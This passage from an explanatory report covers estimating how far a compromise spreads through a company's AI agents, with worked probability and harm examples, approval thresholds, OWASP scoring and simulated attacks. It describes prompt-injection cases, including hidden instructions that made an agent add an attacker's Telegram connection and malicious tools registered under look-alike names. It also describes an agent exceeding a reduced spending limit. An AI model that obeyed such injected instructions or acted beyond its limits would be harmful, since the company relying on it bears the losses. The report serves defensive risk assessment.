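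An attacker can also try again. With the improved checks, one email sways a given worker with probability 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. If the attacker sends 20 emails and their chances are independent, at least one succeeds with probability 1 − 0.95^20 = 0.64, and expected reach rises from 14.5 to about 68. Repeated attempts may gain less than this in practice, as they did in AgentWorm's tests. Even so, an estimate for a single email is a poor guide to the risk from an attacker who can send them for free.

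### Why counting actions misleads

All of these figures still count every action equally. Suppose the company instead rates the harm from misusing each action in points.

| Agent | Actions | Harm per action | Total harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intake | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Records | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| Payments | 20 | 20 | 400 |
| Reporter | 30 | 3 | 90 |

Payments has a fifth of the actions but about three quarters of the 540 points. With the original probabilities, the expected harm of an attack through Intake is 10 + 0.30 × 530 = 169 points.

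The company has money for one improvement. It can remove the 25 permissions that Records doesn't need, or it can improve the checks on Payments to lower the probability of Planner swaying it from 0.6 to 0.1.

| Improvement | Expected reach | Expected harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 37 | 169 |
| Remove 25 permissions from Records | 29.5 | 161.5 |
| Improve the checks on Payments | 32 | 69 |

Removing permissions is the better choice when measured by the number of actions, but it does almost nothing to reduce harm, whereas the checks on Payments prevent more than half of the expected loss.

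Adding up points misses harm that comes from combinations. Suppose leaking bank details would cause another 200 points of harm, and the leak needs both Records and Reporter. Both fall with probability 0.18 if the workers are independent and 0.30 if they always fail together, so the leak adds 36 points to the expected harm in the first case and 60 in the second. Correlation did not change the expected number of actions, but it does change the expected harm when some of that harm needs two agents.

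### Deriving the weights from company records

The points in this example are invented, and a real company has to get them from somewhere. *Bounded Agents* proposes using records that many companies already keep for other purposes. Appendix H ties each of the three ratings behind a resource's weight to a source:

- The extent of the damage is a count of affected people and systems, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.
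- Difficulty of reversal depends on whether the company could undo the damage within its recovery-time objective, the longest it has decided it can wait for a system to be restored.
- Sensitivity comes from the company's existing classification of its data, such as "confidential" or "restricted".

For example, a production database with ratings of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8 has a score of 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.88 with the default weights. The ceiling for a session comes from a business-impact analysis, in which a company works out what it would lose if a given activity failed.

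The ratings come from the records, but someone has to choose how much each rating counts, and that choice can change which resource scores higher. With the default weights, sending an external email scores 0.78 and a customer's personal record scores 0.72. With equal weights on all three ratings, the email would score 0.73 and the customer record 0.77. The paper's one consistency rule is that a resource rated higher on all three factors can't have a lower score. Any weighted average satisfies this rule, so it doesn't help choose between the two sets of weights.

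The scores are also a poor measure of loss. The production database scores 0.88, only about six times the 0.14 for a calendar entry, although losing the database could cost a company thousands of times more. Changing seven calendar entries would use more of an agent's budget (0.98) than damaging the database once. The scores are therefore more useful for ranking resources than for calculating expected harm.

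### The impact score for a single action

*Bounded Agents* uses a separate score to decide when an agent needs approval. For a proposed action a, the impact score is

I(a) = w₁ × irreversibility + w₂ × blast radius + w₃ × data sensitivity,

where each rating lies between 0 and 1 and "blast radius" means the contribution of this one action. If the score exceeds a threshold, the action needs a single-use approval. The approval is tied to the exact details, so an attacker who gets a payment approved can't change the account number afterwards.

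Appendix G describes three ways to set the weights and the threshold. In the first, experts rank a set of actions by severity, and software finds weights that fit their ranking. The paper requires a Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement between two rankings, of at least 0.8. If τ here compares the formula's ranking of ten actions with the experts', the two rankings can order at most 4 of the 45 pairs differently. This method makes the formula consistent with the experts' judgment, which may be wrong.

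A company with records of past incidents can estimate the weights from them instead. Those records would be better evidence, but few companies have had enough incidents involving agents to do this.

The remaining method is to adjust the threshold until fewer than 1% of actions wrongly run without approval and the approval burden is below 15%. If the burden means the share of actions that need approval, an office that takes 1,000 actions a day could still send people up to 150 requests, which would take five hours at two minutes each. Reid and colleagues warn that repeated requests wear reviewers down until they approve by reflex, so a threshold that meets both targets may provide little protection. Measuring the 1% also requires knowing which actions should have had approval.

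A weighted average can hide an extreme rating. Suppose a payment has ratings of 1.0 for irreversibility, 0.1 for blast radius and 0.2 for sensitivity, with weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. It scores 0.48, so it would go through without approval if the threshold were 0.5. None of the three ratings directly measures the amount paid. Operators could fix this by treating large payments as a separate kind of action with higher ratings.

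The paper tests the software that enforces these rules, but only on synthetic benchmarks and with no data from companies using it. It doesn't test whether the scores predict actual losses.

### Links that appear after the review

A configuration review finds the links that existed at setup, but Adversa AI, a security vendor, warns that agents also form links to new tools, data sources and other agents at run time. Reid and colleagues describe a demonstration in which Zenity Labs used hidden instructions to make an OpenClaw agent add a chat connection that an earlier review would not have found. The agent then accepted messages from the attacker's Telegram bot.

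Version 0.8 of OWASP's AIVSS scoring system describes how attackers can exploit software that finds tools automatically. An attacker registers a malicious tool under a name that resembles a legitimate one. An agent looking for a tool then connects to it without anyone at the company having to approve the link or change a setting.

Adding one link between agents can greatly increase the expected harm. Suppose Payments starts reading attachments directly from the folder where Intake saves them, and follows a malicious instruction there with probability 0.6. Payments now stays safe only if the attack fails on both routes. If the routes are independent, the chance that Payments is compromised rises from 0.30 to 1 − 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.72. The expected reach of an attack through Intake rises only from 37 to 45.4, but the expected harm nearly doubles, from 169 points to 337. The true figures would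 be higher, because Payments might also pass the instruction on.

The permissions an agent acts on can also differ from its recorded settings. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a manager lowers a purchasing agent's limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a long negotiation. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above $10,000. Anyone who reviewed the settings after the change would have underestimated what the agent could spend.

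One remedy is to build a second graph from the system's recorded messages, file accesses and tool calls. Any link that appears only in this graph is one the review missed, and the company may be able to remove links that appear only in the configuration. The team needs both graphs because the second can't show links that no agent has used yet.

A stronger remedy is to let agents connect only to services on a fixed list and have software outside the model enforce it. The graph then stays accurate until someone changes the list. This makes the agents less flexible, and Reid and colleagues see that trade-off as a wider problem for risk assessment. Conventional assessors want a complete list of what a system will do, which nobody can write for a general-purpose agent. As a result, many agent projects never get past the experimental stage, and those that do tend to have narrow tasks.

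### Agents that belong to other companies

The office's graph stops at the edge of the company, but a supplier's agent may have written the mail that Intake reads. A framework published by Reid and colleagues in August 2026 sorts multi-agent systems by the minimum set of rules that binds any two of their agents. Those rules largely determine what a security team can test.

| Setting | Who governs the agents | What a team can test |
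| --- | --- | --- |
| Singular | One organization | The whole system |
| Federated | Several organizations under shared rules | Its own agents, and the others in joint exercises |
| Open | Each owner separately, with no common authority | Its own agents against simulated or hostile outsiders |

A company can be wrong about whether its system includes outside agents. If it built a service for human customers and one of them starts using an agent, that agent joins the system even though the company never decided to add it. The company may think the system has five agents when those five are also exchanging messages with dozens of others.

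In the federated setting, the office can't see how a supplier's agent works or how likely it is to be compromised. Reid and colleagues recommend joint tests in a shared environment. If that isn't possible, the office can build its own imitation of the supplier's agent, but the results depend on its guesses about the real one.

In the open setting, they advise treating every outside agent as potentially hostile. A security team estimating exposure would therefore assume that an attack has already arrived and work out what it could reach. Some evidence supports this caution. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, researchers counted 506 attempts at prompt injection in 72 hours, though the count doesn't show how many agents obeyed.

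Boundaries also affect the ratings for harm. Within the office, a manager can undo a wrong database entry. Once money or data reaches another company, the office needs that company's cooperation, or a court, to get it back. An action that crosses the boundary should therefore get a high irreversibility rating, even if the same action within the office gets a low one.

The framework helps a team notice missing arrows, but it contains no probabilities, weights or formula, so the team can't use it to estimate how likely an attacker is to exploit those arrows. Reid and colleagues drew it from published research and conversations with industry, and they say their lists are selective.

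### OWASP's lists and scores

The *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, which OWASP (2025) compiled with more than 100 experts and practitioners, includes an entry on cascading failures. According to Adversa AI, the entry covers the "propagation and amplification of faults rather than their origin". It is a useful reminder for a team that has examined each agent separately to check the connections between them. The list names kinds of risk that many systems share, so it can't show how exposed any particular company is.

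AIVSS is OWASP's attempt to quantify risk. Its own list of ten core risks is ordered by experts' judgment of their severity. Tool misuse is first, access control violations second, cascading failures third, attacks on orchestration fourth, and the inability to trace what agents did ninth.

The score starts from CVSS, a widely used 0-to-10 rating of software flaws, and adjusts it for ten features of agents that can make a flaw worse. Spektion, another security vendor, lists several of them, including memory that persists between sessions, unpredictable behavior and delegation to other agents. The score also accounts for existing defenses.

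A common scale lets a company compare many flaws quickly, but AIVSS has three weaknesses as an estimate of blast radius. Delegation is only one of its ten features. A single rating also can't replace a graph of the agents. In the office, the same weakness in Planner would cause much more harm if Planner could instruct Payments than if it could instruct only Records. The third weakness is that AIVSS builds on CVSS. According to Lakera's *Why We Need OWASP's AIVSS*, CVSS handles chained attacks poorly, and different analysts give the same flaw different scores. Lakera sells security for AI systems, so it has an interest in the argument, but its point about chained attacks is relevant here because a graph of agents is meant to capture them.

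The third weakness is that the ratings are ordinal, so they rank risks without measuring the distance between them. OWASP warns about this in its own document. A risk scored 8 is worse than one scored 4, but it may not be twice as bad. A team shouldn't multiply such scores by probabilities and treat the result as an expected loss.

### Simulating a compromise

A simulated compromise can test both parts of the estimate. To test reach, the team takes control of one agent in a copy of the system with fake accounts and assumes that every model obeys the attacker, as in the *Bounded Agents* tests. Any harmful action that succeeds shows a path the defenses leave open, even if a model would rarely take it.

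To estimate how likely an attack is to spread, the team repeats it many times without scripting the models' responses. In 50 simulated attacks through Intake, the original probabilities predict about 5 complete takeovers if the workers fail independently and 15 if they always fail together. Because the average reach would be close to 37 in both cases, the team should also record which agents were compromised in each run.

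Small tests leave a lot of uncertainty. If Planner's instruction sways a worker in 12 of 20 trials, the best estimate of the probability is 0.6, but the true value could plausibly be from about 0.36 to 0.81. The expected reach would lie between about 26 and 46, even if the team knew the exact chance of swaying Planner.

Reid and colleagues recommend starting with a few agents and a narrow range of actions in an isolated environment, then making the test more realistic. They also suggest causing failures on purpose, for example by making an agent unavailable, delaying its answers or corrupting its output. In the office, testers could turn Records off and see whether Payments accepts an account number straight from an email instead. A path like this exists only when part of the system has failed, so a test with everything working would miss it.

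The test should also include the people who approve actions. The team can slip known bad payments into the approval queue during an ordinary working day. If reviewers approve 8 out of 10 of them, the chance that an attack through Intake gets a payment made falls only from 0.30 to 0.30 × 0.8 = 0.24. A team that assumed reviewers catch every bad payment would have estimated that chance as zero.

Simulated results also go out of date as agents adapt to one another and the company changes its models. The number of possible situations grows rapidly with each added agent, and Reid and colleagues describe a wide gap between what current tests cover and what happens in deployment. A simulation can prove that an attack path exists but can't rule one out, since an attack may fail only because the testers chose the wrong words.

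### Checking the estimates against incidents

None of the four approaches comes with published evidence that its estimates match real incidents. The advice in Help Net Security includes no data, the framework by Reid and colleagues makes no numerical predictions, and *Bounded Agents* was tested only on benchmarks. OWASP's scoring document includes a survey of its contributors but does not compare scores with losses.

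Little data exists for such a comparison. Reid and colleagues point out that public databases record harm only after it becomes known, and that companies have reputational reasons to stay quiet about failures they contained. The known cases are therefore mostly dramatic ones, a poor basis for estimating how often an attack stops at the first agent.

Vendors' surveys don't fill the gap. The 1Password survey described earlier relies on what employees know and choose to report. More importantly, the share of companies with excessive permissions is not the probability that Planner obeys Intake, so a team that substituted one for the other would get a precise-looking but unfounded estimate.

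A single incident can show that an estimate of reach was too low, as the messages in OpenAI's package store did, but it can rarely show that an estimate was too high. The damage at Hugging Face was modest, for example, but the agents may have had more reach than they used.

Probabilities are even harder to check. If Intake has a 5% chance of being compromised each month, it has a 54% chance of going a full year without a compromise. At 20% a month, that chance is still about 7%. One year without a compromise is therefore weak evidence that the office is safe.

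A company can learn more from each incident if it saved a dated copy of its graph beforehand. If the attacker took a path that isn't on the graph, the inventory was incomplete, and the team should look for similar gaps elsewhere. If the path is on the graph with a probability of 1%, the team may have been unlucky or the estimate may have been too low. Repeating the attack in a simulation is the quickest way to find out which.
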